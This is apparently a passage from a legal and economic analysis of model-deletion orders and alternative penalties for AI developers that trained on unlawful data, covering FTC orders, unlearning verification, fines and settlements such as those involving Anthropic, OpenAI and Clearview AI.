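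Testing a model is a poor way to find out whether the developer has removed particular data. Luo and colleagues trained 502 models, leaving out one item at a time, so they knew that each item was truly absent. Many of these deletions still went undetected, so an honest developer could fail such a test. In 7.8% of cases, they could detect the deletion only by looking deeper into the model's internal activity.

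If a test in effect tracks only one article, a developer who removes just that article may appear to have removed the whole archive. Luo and colleagues also prove that, for a common type of test, the number of independent measurements needed to recognise the removal of any set of m items out of n grows at least in proportion to m × log(n/m). A regulator checking for one known archive has an easier task, since it does not need to recognise every possible deletion.

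A dishonest developer may pass a regulator's checks. Yang and Yeung built models that still held the facts but had their scores for the correct answers reduced by a fixed amount. In 12 of 45 cases, these models passed every check that relied on questioning the model. Only one of the 45 honestly retrained models passed a stricter set of checks. Even two honest retrainings differ somewhat, so a regulator that demands a near-perfect match will reject developers that did exactly as it ordered.

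Records of the work can provide better evidence. At $2 per chip-hour, the laboratory's $33 million rebuild needs about 16 million chip-hours. If the laboratory says it retrained from scratch but its suppliers billed it for only one million chip-hours, it probably distilled the old model or trained it further. A regulator could also require a list of the new run's training data and a set of checkpoints, which should show the model learning from scratch.

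Straub suggests that the government might keep a copy of a deleted model in case someone needs it later. An investigator could compare a new product with that copy to check whether both make the same unusual mistakes. But the copy would contain any private data that the original did, so the government would have to keep it secure.

The regulator must also check the software and data connected to the model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that combine a model with search, stored memory and other software. It concludes that testing the model is not enough to show that data has gone from the rest of the system, or that it will not return after later updates. For example, a developer could remove the news archive from its model but leave it in the database that the model searches.

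### What users and the public lose

A $333 million fine would cost the laboratory as much as deletion, but the money would go to the public. Deletion uses up $33 million of computing and other resources when the laboratory rebuilds the model. Society may also lose some of the $300 million in missed profit, depending on how much of that business goes to competitors.

Suppose competitors earn an extra $200 million while the laboratory has no model, and customers lose $60 million from switching and from worse service. The total loss to society is then $193 million:

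- $33 million spent on the rebuild
- $100 million of profit that nobody earns
- $60 million lost by customers

Deletion is better than the fine only if it prevents at least $193 million of harm that would continue after the laboratory paid. That is unlikely here, because the violation did $10 million of harm in total, but it could be true of a model that exposed medical records or gave dangerous instructions. After the successor arrives, deletion costs society very little, so a modest continuing harm would justify it.

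How much customers lose depends on how they use the model. A company that has only written instructions for it can probably move to a competitor's model quickly. One that has fine-tuned the model on its own data must do that work again, and a hospital may have to repeat its safety checks. L excludes these losses, so a regulator that looks only at the developer's burden will underestimate the cost of deletion.

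In a private lawsuit, the two sides may avoid the waste by bargaining. Suppose a publisher wins a deletion order against the laboratory but would accept $10 million instead. The laboratory would pay up to $333 million to keep the model, so both gain from any payment between those sums. Wilf-Townsend thinks such bargaining is reasonable when the model owes most of its value to the plaintiff's data, because the plaintiff can then capture much of that value. When the data contributed little, the threat of deletion lets a plaintiff demand far more than it lost.

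Public regulators have less room to bargain than private plaintiffs. As Wilf-Townsend notes, a regulator may not consider it legitimate to take money for letting a company keep profiting from a violation. It also does not know how much the victims would accept to let the company keep the model. So a regulator that orders deletion should be more confident than a private plaintiff that the model is worth destroying.

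### Selling, sharing or licensing the model

Straub compares deletion to a financial regulator seizing a wrongdoer's profits and burning the cash. He would rather make most models that would otherwise be deleted available to the public, so that competitors, researchers and non-profit organisations could use them. The developer would keep its copy but lose its advantage. He argues that this could be a stronger deterrent than deletion, because a developer that deletes its model can build another and regain its lead.

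If competition from the released model cut the laboratory's expected profit from $500 million to $100 million, release would cost it $400 million, compared with $333 million for deletion. The laboratory could reduce that loss by launching a better model, but not by rebuilding the same one. The $400 million would still be unrelated to the $10 million of harm.

Release is also irreversible. Straub would remove personal data first, or limit access to approved researchers if it cannot be removed, but the unlearning tests suggest that removing data from a model's weights is difficult. Publishing a model trained on stolen medical records could do more harm than leaving it with the developer. A newspaper whose articles were copied would gain nothing from letting everyone else use the model too. Release is most suitable when the unlawful data was not sensitive and the people it came from do not object.

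A court could instead sell the model and give the proceeds to the victims or the public. If the buyer kept the service running, customers would avoid an interruption. The laboratory would lose at least as much as it would from deletion, because it would have to build a new model and then compete with the buyer. The buyer would need enough computing power to run the model and a legal right to use it, perhaps through a licence from the publisher. If the model had a dangerous objective, selling it would not remove that objective.

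If the court let the laboratory bid, the laboratory would pay up to $333 million to avoid rebuilding, and more to keep the model away from a competitor. But it would only need to outbid the others, so it might pay much less. The sale would in effect become a fine based on what the model was worth to other buyers. The regulator would not have to estimate V, R or D, but the amount would again be unrelated to the harm.

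Wilf-Townsend also proposes a compulsory licence as an alternative. The developer would keep its model and pay the owner of the data each time an output was sufficiently similar to the protected work. This would give the developer a reason to reduce such outputs by whatever method was cheapest, and a court could set the fee above the owner's loss to strengthen the incentive. The court would still have to decide how similar an output must be to trigger the fee, and to trust a system to count those outputs. If the fee applied to a text that matched 90% of an article but not to one that matched 89%, the developer could avoid it by changing a few words.

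## Reading the record of deletion and retraining orders

Most of the public record on model deletion comes from the FTC. Wilf-Townsend collects the wording of the nine FTC orders in the table. A tenth, from 2024, concerned a biased face-recognition system at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

| Date | Company | Alleged violation | Models covered | Key wording | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Told Facebook users an app would not collect identifiable data | Personality prediction | "originated, in whole or in part, from" | None |
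| May 2021 | Everalbum | Misled users about face recognition and the deletion of photos | Face recognition | "developed in whole or in part using" | None |
| March 2022 | WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo | Collected children's data without parents' consent | Any built on data from a children's weight-loss app | Nearly identical to Everalbum's | $1.5 million |
| June 2023 | Ring | Mishandled customers' home videos | Any built by reviewing and annotating the videos | "in whole or in part", "unless such deletion is technically infeasible" | $5.8 million |
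| June 2023 | Edmodo | Broke children's privacy law | Any built on pupils' data | "developed in whole or in part using" | None (court suspended a $6 million penalty) |
| April 2024 | X-Mode | Sold sensitive location data | Any built on that data | "in whole or part" | None |
| June 2024 | Avast | Sold browsing data after promising privacy | Any built on that data | "based on" | $16.5 million |
| January 2025 | Mobilewalla | Sold location data without checking for consent | Any built on that data | Similar to X-Mode's | None |
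| January 2025 | Gravy Analytics | Sold location data without checking for consent | Any built on that data | Similar to X-Mode's | None |

Only WW, Ring and Avast paid anything, a total of $23.8 million. The orders cover models built "in whole or in part" from the data at issue. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, points out that WW therefore had to delete a model even if it had collected most of the training data lawfully. WW could keep a child's data if the parents later consented, according to the FTC (2022).

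### What deletion cost the first two companies

Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission*, the FTC's 2019 ruling on Cambridge Analytica, describes how the company built its model. It worked with an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, whose Facebook app paid people a few dollars to answer a survey and share their profiles. Half at first refused to share, so the app added a promise not to download their names or other identifying information. It collected their Facebook IDs anyway. Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans took part, and the app also gathered data on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. Kogan trained an algorithm to predict the participants' personalities from the pages they had "liked", then used it to score the friends, who had never seen the survey.

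Cambridge Analytica and an affiliate paid a little over $500,000 for the app and the analysis, which is close to a training cost. A fine of 10% of that amount would have been about $50,000, for a deception that exposed at least 30 million identifiable Americans.

The company had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, eighteen months before the order. It never answered the FTC's complaint, so the commission took the alleged facts as true and ruled on them. (The company did not consent to the order, although Wilf-Townsend lists it as a consent order.) A bankrupt company expects no more profit from its model, so deletion cost it roughly nothing. A fine would have achieved no more. Unlike a fine, however, the FTC's *Final Order* barred anyone who took over the business from using the algorithms, because it bound the company's successors.

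The same case gives a reason to distrust promises of deletion. When newspapers reported on the data in December 2015, Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete it. Kogan and the affiliate certified that they had, but Phillips found that other people or companies still held the data years later. The FTC's order therefore required a sworn list, within ten days, of everyone who had received the data.

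Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition, which it sold to businesses and governments. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy every model developed with the customers' biometric data and to confirm this under penalty of perjury. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

By the time of the order, the company had little left to lose. Paravision, as it now calls itself, told the FTC in its 2022 compliance report that it had closed the app in September 2020, about seven months before the order. It added that none of the technology it was selling had been trained on Ever photos. Biometric Update, a trade publication, quotes the company as saying that it released its new face-recognition model in September 2020.

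Enforcement may still have cost Everalbum money. If it built the new model because it expected an order, the investigation imposed the replacement cost (R) before the FTC had ordered anything, without interrupting sales. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have built that model anyway. Paravision reports that it now trains only on public datasets, pictures of employees who agree in writing, and images bought from suppliers who must obtain consent. The FTC wanted this change in behaviour, but the evidence for it is the company's own account.

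The 90-day deadline would also matter to a company with more money at stake. The hypothetical laboratory in the earlier example needs six months to rebuild a model that earns $50 million a month. If it can sell the old model for the first three months, it loses $150 million in sales instead of $300 million, and deletion costs it $183 million instead of $333 million. The order against Cambridge Analytica allowed only ten days after it took effect.

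### Ring's exception and Alexa's lighter order

Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, had to delete models built from its customers' videos "unless such deletion is technically infeasible". The exception matters little for a standalone model, because any company can delete a file. It could matter much more if the company has merged the model into a larger product or used it to train another. A developer could then argue that the offending part is too entangled to remove, and the more thoroughly the developer has used the unlawful data, the stronger that argument becomes. An order with this exception needs to require a substitute when deletion is infeasible, such as a fine or a complete retraining. Otherwise it rewards developers for making their systems hard to take apart.

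A month after the Ring order, Amazon itself accepted an order with different terms. The FTC had charged that Amazon used children's recordings to train the voice recognition in its Alexa assistant and misled parents who asked it to delete them. Amazon paid $25 million. Wilf-Townsend notes that the order did not require Amazon to delete anything it had already built with the recordings. Once Amazon had deleted recordings as the law required, it could not "subsequently use such information for the creation or improvement" of its products.

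The Alexa order leaves the existing model with its remaining value (V), including whatever the unlawful recordings added. It therefore differs from model deletion, although some commentators count it as such. If the laboratory had copied a news archive and received an order of this kind, it would have kept the whole $500 million it expected to earn.

We can't tell from the Alexa and Ring settlements alone why the FTC asked for less in the Alexa case, even though it reached both with the same corporate group in the same summer. The FTC may have been reluctant to destroy valuable models, since Alexa's voice recognition was central to a product used by millions of people, while the Ring order covered models from one review of videos. But the violations also differed, and the terms of a settlement depend on what each side could get.

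### Why the FTC turned to deletion

The FTC had a practical reason to want a non-monetary remedy. Most of its privacy cases rest on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. When an advocacy group complained that Everalbum was paying nothing, the FTC (2021) replied that Section 5 does not allow it to seek civil penalties for a first offence. The agency could ask courts to make a company return its gains, but the Supreme Court took away much of that power in April 2021. It ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b), the provision the agency had relied on, did not authorise such requests.

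Freeman and Bowling (2026) write in *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* that the agency then signalled it would rely more on other penalties, including deletion, which could harm a business more in the long run than a monetary penalty. *Facial Recognition Tech and Biometrics Under Scrutiny at FTC* had already suggested in January 2021 that it might be no coincidence that the FTC was seeking deletion from Everalbum while the Supreme Court was considering the agency's power to obtain money.

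The timing supports only part of this explanation. The FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete its algorithms seventeen months before the ruling. It also obtained deletion from WW under the children's privacy law, which allows civil penalties. Avast paid $16.5 million in a settlement after the ruling. The loss of monetary relief helps explain why deletion spread, but the idea came from a dispute inside the commission about what companies could keep.

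Commissioner Rohit Chopra was the main critic. He dissented over YouTube and opposed the FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook, which also let the company keep technology it had built on unlawfully obtained data. Cooley's *FTC Requires App Developer to Obtain Users' Express Consent* (2021), a law firm's note on the Everalbum case, quotes his complaint that such technology owed much of its value to "ill-gotten data". In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), he called the Everalbum order "an important course correction" and argued that the FTC should deprive wrongdoers of technology they build by unlawfully collecting people's faces.

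His colleague Rebecca Slaughter made the case in terms of incentives, telling Digiday in *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* that she wanted remedies to address why companies collect data unlawfully, not just "the surface-level practice that's problematic".

Deletion orders still depend on fines, because a company may disobey. Perkins Coie, another law firm, put the maximum penalty for breaking the Everalbum settlement at a little over $43,000 per violation. Under the FTC Act, each day of continuing disobedience is a separate violation, so keeping a forbidden model for a year could cost about $16 million at that rate. The laboratory would rather pay that than lose $333 million. A court could also order it to comply, but the FTC would first have to discover that the laboratory still had the model.

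### The retreat in 2026

In 2022 the FTC considered writing the remedy into its rules, but its leadership has since changed. President Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and by May 2026 only two of the five seats were filled. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that Mark Meador, one of the two remaining commissioners, told a conference on March 30 that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He did not rule them out, but said a remedy had to solve the problem.

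On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an outside company access to nearly three million users' photos, along with their locations and other details, against its own privacy policy. OkCupid's founders had invested in the outside company. The FTC also alleged that OkCupid and Match had tried to conceal the transfer and obstruct the investigation. The settlement forbids them to misrepresent their privacy practices but requires no payment or deletion.

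The outside company was Clarifai, which used the photos to train face-recognition models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7 that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress nine days later that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and no order required the deletions. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and nobody has established whether copies or derived models survive elsewhere.

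The photos were handed over in 2014, almost twelve years before the models were deleted. Face recognition has improved so much since then that a model from that period would probably be worth little, though it could be worth more if Clarifai had kept updating it. The other cases were slow as well. Cambridge Analytica's app began collecting data in 2014, five years before the order, and the order against Everalbum came two years after the company stopped turning on face recognition by default. The laboratory's model had a successor within ten months. If enforcement against general-purpose models takes even two years, most deletion orders will arrive when the model is nearly worthless.

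The settlement also bound OkCupid, which gave the data away, but not Clarifai, which trained on it. An order telling OkCupid to delete its models would have left Clarifai's untouched. The FTC's order against General Motors, finalised in January 2026, goes further. General Motors had sold data on its customers' driving, and Freeman and Bowling report that the order requires every outside recipient to delete the data it received. A recipient could still have a model it had trained on that data, however.

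The recent cases are too few to show that the US has stopped using deletion as a remedy. Disney's $10 million settlement over children's data did not include deletion either, but the FTC had left it out of some cases before its leadership changed. Freeman and Bowling call deletion "a very powerful tool to abandon" and think it is unclear what the current commission will do.

### Powers outside the United States

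In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese company Alipay to destroy a model it had built for Apple. The model scored how likely each customer was to have enough money in their account. Alipay built it using data on about 40 million people, which Kakao Pay, a Korean payment company, had sent without their consent. The regulator also fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won ($4 million) and Apple a smaller sum. The deletion order applied to the company that held the model, whereas OkCupid's settlement included no such order.

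European data protection authorities can order a company to erase personal data it has processed unlawfully. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, concluded that an authority could order an AI developer to erase the unlawful part of a training set or, if that is not possible, the whole set or the model. The authority must consider whether such an order is proportionate, which the FTC's "in whole or in part" wording does not require.

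Italy's data protection authority showed in 2023 that regulators will act against a leading general-purpose system without ordering its deletion or retraining. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The service returned after OpenAI gave users more information about their data and more control over it. OpenAI lost some sales in Italy but kept its models.

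The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power over general-purpose models. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and can fine a provider that does not comply. After a recall, the developer still has the weights, so it does not have to pay for a new training run and can keep selling the model elsewhere. If the laboratory expected a fifth of its $500 million profit to come from Europe, a permanent recall would cost it $100 million. It would lose less if it could correct the fault and return to the market. A recall is therefore better suited than deletion to a model with a bad objective, which further training may be able to correct.

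China has the rule closest to a retraining order. Under its measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers its service producing unlawful content must stop it, correct the fault through steps such as training the model further, and report to the authorities. An earlier draft gave providers three months to complete the training, but the final version sets no deadline. The model's output triggers the duty, not the source of its training data. Complying will usually require some post-training, at a small fraction of what the model cost to build. None of the nine FTC orders requires a company to retrain a model, so each company can decide whether a replacement is worth building.

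### What a record of settlements can prove

Eight of the nine orders are settlements, and the ninth went unopposed. Wilf-Townsend found that by 2025 no court had ruled on when model deletion is appropriate, and no company had challenged the FTC's authority to demand it. Everalbum waived its right to do so in its agreement. Slaughter bases the authority on the FTC's general power to order relief that fits the violation. Phillips's opinion cites Supreme Court decisions that let the agency frame its orders broadly enough to prevent similar violations, but gives no separate justification for destroying algorithms. After the *AMG* ruling, a company with a valuable model would have good reason to test whether that general power covers model deletion.

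Companies that settle are also a biased sample. A company that expects to lose almost nothing from deletion will sign, especially if it pays no fine, while one that expects to lose $333 million will fight, offer money instead or delay until the model is obsolete. The orders on record therefore probably cost the companies little, and they are weak evidence of what would happen if a regulator tried to delete a model its owner badly wanted to keep.

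The models in these cases were all specialised ones that recognised faces, scored personalities, predicted bank balances or sorted people for advertisers. None of the orders covered a leading general-purpose model. The first order to do so may come from a private lawsuit, since US copyright law expressly allows courts to order the destruction of articles used to make unlawful copies. The New York Times has asked for the destruction of every GPT model that incorporates its work, in a suit that was still under way when Wilf-Townsend's article appeared in 2025. According to a count he cites, four of the 16 copyright complaints against generative AI companies had requested something similar by early 2024.

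The case for deletion as a deterrent consists mostly of predictions. Wilf-Townsend collects praise from lawyers and scholars who expected deletion to make companies more careful because of how much a company stands to lose. Paravision's new sources of data are consistent with that, but we can't use one company's report to separate the effect of the order from that of bad publicity or new state laws on biometric data. A proper test would compare what companies spent on licences and data checks before and after the first orders, and include companies outside the FTC's jurisdiction.

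### When a harsher penalty deters less

The enforcement probability (q) covers both the chance that a regulator proves a violation and the chance that it then imposes the penalty. Once a regulator has proved a violation, it may be likely to impose an ordinary fine. It is probably less likely to order deletion when the model is more valuable, because more customers depend on the model, its owner can afford a longer fight and the regulator would be held responsible for more harm if it made a mistake.

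A developer that breaks the law expects to lose q·L, where q is the probability of deletion and L is the developer's loss from it. When L rises, this expected loss still falls if q drops by a larger percentage. The table uses the invented start-up and laboratory from the earlier example, assumes that the regulator proves 25% of violations, and varies how often the regulator then insists on deletion.

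| Developer | Loss from deletion (L) | Proven cases that end in deletion | Expected loss (q·L) | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $4.8 million | 90% | $1.1 million | $1 million |
| Laboratory | $333 million | 12% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Laboratory | $333 million | 5% | $4.2 million | $10 million |
| Laboratory | $333 million | 1% | $0.8 million | $10 million |

Deletion would cost the laboratory about 70 times as much as the start-up. But if the regulator carries it out in only 1% of the cases it proves against such laboratories, the laboratory has less to fear than the start-up, despite having done ten times the harm. The threat is about right at 12% and too strong above that.

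The record is consistent with this kind of reluctance, but the percentages cannot be derived from it. Amazon kept its Alexa models, Facebook and YouTube kept theirs, and the companies that lost models include one that was bankrupt and one that could not pay its fine. Some of that difference arose because the FTC settled with Facebook and YouTube before it had adopted deletion as a remedy. Wilf-Townsend considers deletion plausibly reasonable in all the cases where the FTC has used it, so the agency may have been choosing cases that were suitable and not merely easy.

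How much the regulator's reluctance to order deletion matters depends on what it does instead. Suppose it orders deletion in 1% of the cases it proves against laboratories like this one, and imposes the harm-based fine of $40 million in the other 99%. The laboratory then expects to lose $10.7 million, slightly more than the harm it did, so its incentive to take care is about right. But the FTC cannot fine a company for a first offence under Section 5. If it decides that a model is too valuable to destroy, it may have to settle for a promise of better behaviour, as it did with OkCupid.

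## Comparing the fines and settlements developers have paid

The FTC's nine deletion orders brought in a total of $23.8 million. Developers have agreed to pay far more in cases where they kept their models. The table lists the main payments over data used to build models, along with one fine that a court later annulled.

| Payer | Amount | Conduct | Share of that year's revenue | The model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
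| Google, 2019 | $170 million | Collected children's data on YouTube without parents' consent | 0.1% | Kept |
| Facebook, 2019 | $5 billion | Broke an earlier FTC order on privacy | 7% | Kept |
| Meta (formerly Facebook), 2024 | $1.4 billion | Used face recognition on Texans without consent | 0.9% | Face recognition on Facebook closed in 2021 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | €15 million (annulled in 2026) | Trained ChatGPT on personal data without a legal basis, among other violations | 0.4% | Kept |
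| Anthropic, 2025 | $1.5 billion | Downloaded pirated books | 9% of the revenue in its 2026 prospectus | Kept |

Google's parent company earned the $170 million in about nine hours. The Texas case concerned a Facebook feature that suggested names for the faces in users' photos. In November 2021, three months before Texas sued, Facebook closed the feature and deleted more than a billion people's face templates. But it kept DeepFace, the software behind the feature.

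### Which payments exceeded the cost of training

There are no public estimates of what it cost to train the models in the Google, Facebook and Texas cases. But even in 2026 the most expensive training run on record cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the $5 billion and $1.4 billion payments almost certainly exceeded the cost of training any model involved. Google's $170 million payment probably did too, because the largest language models of that period cost a few million dollars to train. However, Google retrains YouTube's recommendation system constantly, so that system has no single training cost.

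OpenAI's fine was worth $15.6 million, or 39% of the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimate GPT-4's final training run cost.

Most of Anthropic's recent models each used less than about $225 million of computing to train. Its settlement was more than six times that amount, while a fine of 10% of training cost would have been at most about $22.5 million for any one of those models.

The largest of these sums have little to do with the cost of training because the laws behind them set damages per victim or per work. Illinois's biometric privacy law, for example, sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a claim under it. *In re: Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, lists smaller biometric settlements by Google ($100 million), TikTok ($92 million) and Snap ($35 million).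 These damages are a crude version of a harm-based fine because they rise with the number of people affected, so a developer can owe an enormous sum over a model that was cheap to train.

### Anthropic and the pirated books

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The following summer, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites (Associated Press, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). The company settled for $1.5 billion that September, and a second judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

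Anthropic is paying about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes that this is four times the $750 minimum that copyright law sets for ordinary infringement. The legal maximum is $150,000 per work, which would have come to $72 billion. Silicon Canals reports that the payments run in four instalments from October 2025 to September 2027.

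The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and all copies made from them, but not to delete any model. Anthropic told the court that the training data for its commercially released models included nothing from the two pirate collections. If that is right, there was no commercial model to delete. The authors gave up only their claims over past copying, so they can still sue over what the models write.

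Whether $1.5 billion is enough to deter piracy depends on what it would have cost to buy the books. Alsup's ruling allowed developers to train on books they had bought, and he put the number of pirated copies at more than seven million. At a hypothetical price of $25 each, seven million books would have cost $175 million. A developer facing a possible $1.5 billion penalty would therefore expect to spend less by buying the books if the chance of enforcement were above about 12%.

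If the law had required a licence to train, the same settlement would have been too small to deter piracy. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in which an AI company paid $5,000 per title for three years of use. At that price, licensing the 482,460 works would have cost $2.4 billion, so a developer certain of being caught would still have saved money by pirating them.

Anthropic can easily afford the settlement now. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) is the source of the table's revenue figure, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's funds at $131 billion. When Anthropic settled, its sales were running at about $5 billion a year, so the same payment was about 30% of annual revenue. A fast-growing company may struggle to pay a penalty when it is set but find it minor by the time the last instalment is due.

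### Italy's fine on OpenAI

The Italian authority that had briefly forced ChatGPT out of the country in 2023 fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, and also faulted its privacy notices, its lack of age checks and its failure to report a data breach. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate. According to Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024), the company said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period under investigation, which implies revenue of about €750,000.

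On March 18, 2026, a court in Rome annulled the fine without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), cross-border cases go to the authority in the country where a company has its main European office. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. The court held that Italy should have passed the case to Ireland at that point. The Irish authority can still take up the allegations.

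Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record on generative AI as one fine and "zero survivors". OpenAI had to provide a guarantee for the full €15 million fine while it appealed, so the state could have collected if the company had lost.

Moving a case to Ireland also affects when a company pays. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the Irish authority has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but companies have paid barely €20 million, or 0.4%. A court has to confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and many are under appeal, so the final share should be higher. Delay alone weakens a fine much less than non-payment does. If, for illustration, a company can earn 8% a year on its money, waiting five years to pay €100 million reduces the cost to about €68 million in today's terms.

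PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) cites official data showing that only 1.3% of GDPR cases from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. Many of those cases were probably minor or unfounded complaints, so 1.3% is not the chance that a serious violation leads to a penalty. Still, we can infer little about the enforcement probability (q) from large headline fines.

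### Clearview AI: a company that did not pay

Clearview AI, based in New York, copies photographs of faces from public websites and turns each face into a set of measurements. A customer can upload a picture of a stranger to find other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. Its customers once included private companies, but it now sells only to US government agencies and their contractors.

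European regulators fined the company repeatedly and ordered it to stop collecting people's data or delete what it had.

| Country | Fine | Order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete | Unpaid |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting and delete | Under appeal |
| Greece, 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete | Unpaid |
| France, 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 | Stop collecting without a legal basis and delete | Unpaid |
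| Netherlands, 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for continuing | Stop the violations | Unpaid |

Clearview AI's EU fines total €95.7 million, including the French penalty of 2023. The European Data Protection Board's *Facial recognition* says France imposed that penalty because Clearview sent no proof that it had complied with the order. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that the company has not paid the EU fines and did not contest most of the decisions. Clearview has no office or staff in the EU, and the authorities have found no way to collect the fines in the United States.

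The deletion orders were no more effective. Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024), a Dutch news report, put Clearview's database at 30 billion photographs. A year later the company claimed more than 60 billion, according to the privacy group noyb. The orders covered photographs and face measurements, not the software that compares them, but an order to destroy the software would have met the same obstacle.

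Regulators and campaigners have therefore turned to people they may be able to reach. The Dutch authority raised the possibility of penalising Clearview's directors personally and warned that using the service was illegal. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could lead to the company's executives being arrested if they travel to Europe. Even unpaid fines can keep a company out of a market, because it would have to settle them before opening an office there. Clearview then loses potential European profits, but this does not protect the Europeans already in its database.

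Britain is the only European country in which Clearview appealed. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the UK regulator had no power to act against the company, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal began hearing the case in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview argued that a data deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The company evidently takes the order more seriously than the fine, at least where it is defending itself in court.

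### Paying victims with a share of the company

In the United States, courts could reach Clearview, but it did not have enough money. People whose faces were in the database brought class actions starting in 2020. The retired judge who mediated the talks said Clearview could not pay a judgment "in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions of dollars". At $1,000 a person under the Illinois law, claims by 225,000 people, less than 2% of the state's population, would equal the company's entire estimated value of $225 million.

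The settlement gave the victims the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million at that valuation. They would be paid if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell their claim to an investor or, until September 2027, demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business.

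Hamilton and two other judges threw out the approval on July 13, 2026, because nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get the least when the settlement was divided. Illinois residents were to get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. The judges found nothing inherently wrong with paying in equity or with not ordering the company to change its business. The case went back to the lower court, so the victims have yet to receive anything under the settlement.

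A stake in the company avoids part of the judgment-proof problem, because victims receive a share of whatever the company becomes worth instead of a sum it cannot pay. It also gives them an interest in the company's success, and two of them objected that this tied their compensation to the growth of the invasion of privacy they had sued to stop.

A 23% stake in Clearview is a weak deterrent. Even if the founders had known from the start that they would lose it, copying the photographs would have left them and their investors with 77% of a $225 million company, or $173 million. The penalty would have deterred them only if a lawful version of the business had been worth more than that. A larger stake would deter more, but the mediator reported that too large a share might have driven away the new investors Clearview needed to survive.

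Clearview has changed its conduct in response to clear American rules that courts could enforce. To settle a separate case in 2022, it accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except as Illinois law allows. Hamilton adds that when other states passed biometric privacy laws, the company let their residents opt out or stopped doing business there. The European fines, by contrast, produced no visible change in what it collected.

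### Evidence that fines change conduct

The best evidence that fines deter companies comes from outside AI. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. An additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds the following year. Mills that had not been fined improved almost as much as the one that had, apparently because they concluded that the regulator was serious. Non-monetary sanctions, such as warning letters, had no detectable effect.

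Mills regularly report what they discharge, and inspectors can test the water. A developer's training data is much harder to check from outside, so a fine on one developer may do less than a fine on one mill to convince others that they will be caught.

Broader research on corporate crime gives less support for relying on fines alone. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of dozens of studies. Punishment alone had no clear effect, but combinations of measures, such as inspections, advice and penalties, reduced offending. The studies covered very different offences and penalties, and few were experiments, so the review does not establish that a large, reliable fine would fail.

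Studies of data protection have trouble separating the effects of fines from those of the laws behind them. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology services, such as advertising trackers, on more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, websites used 15% fewer of these services for visitors from the EU. No authority had yet imposed a major GDPR fine, so the new law and the fear of future fines must explain the drop. The overall drop disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted for advertising services, which regulators were watching most closely. This fits the idea that companies respond to a new rule and then relax if nobody enforces it.

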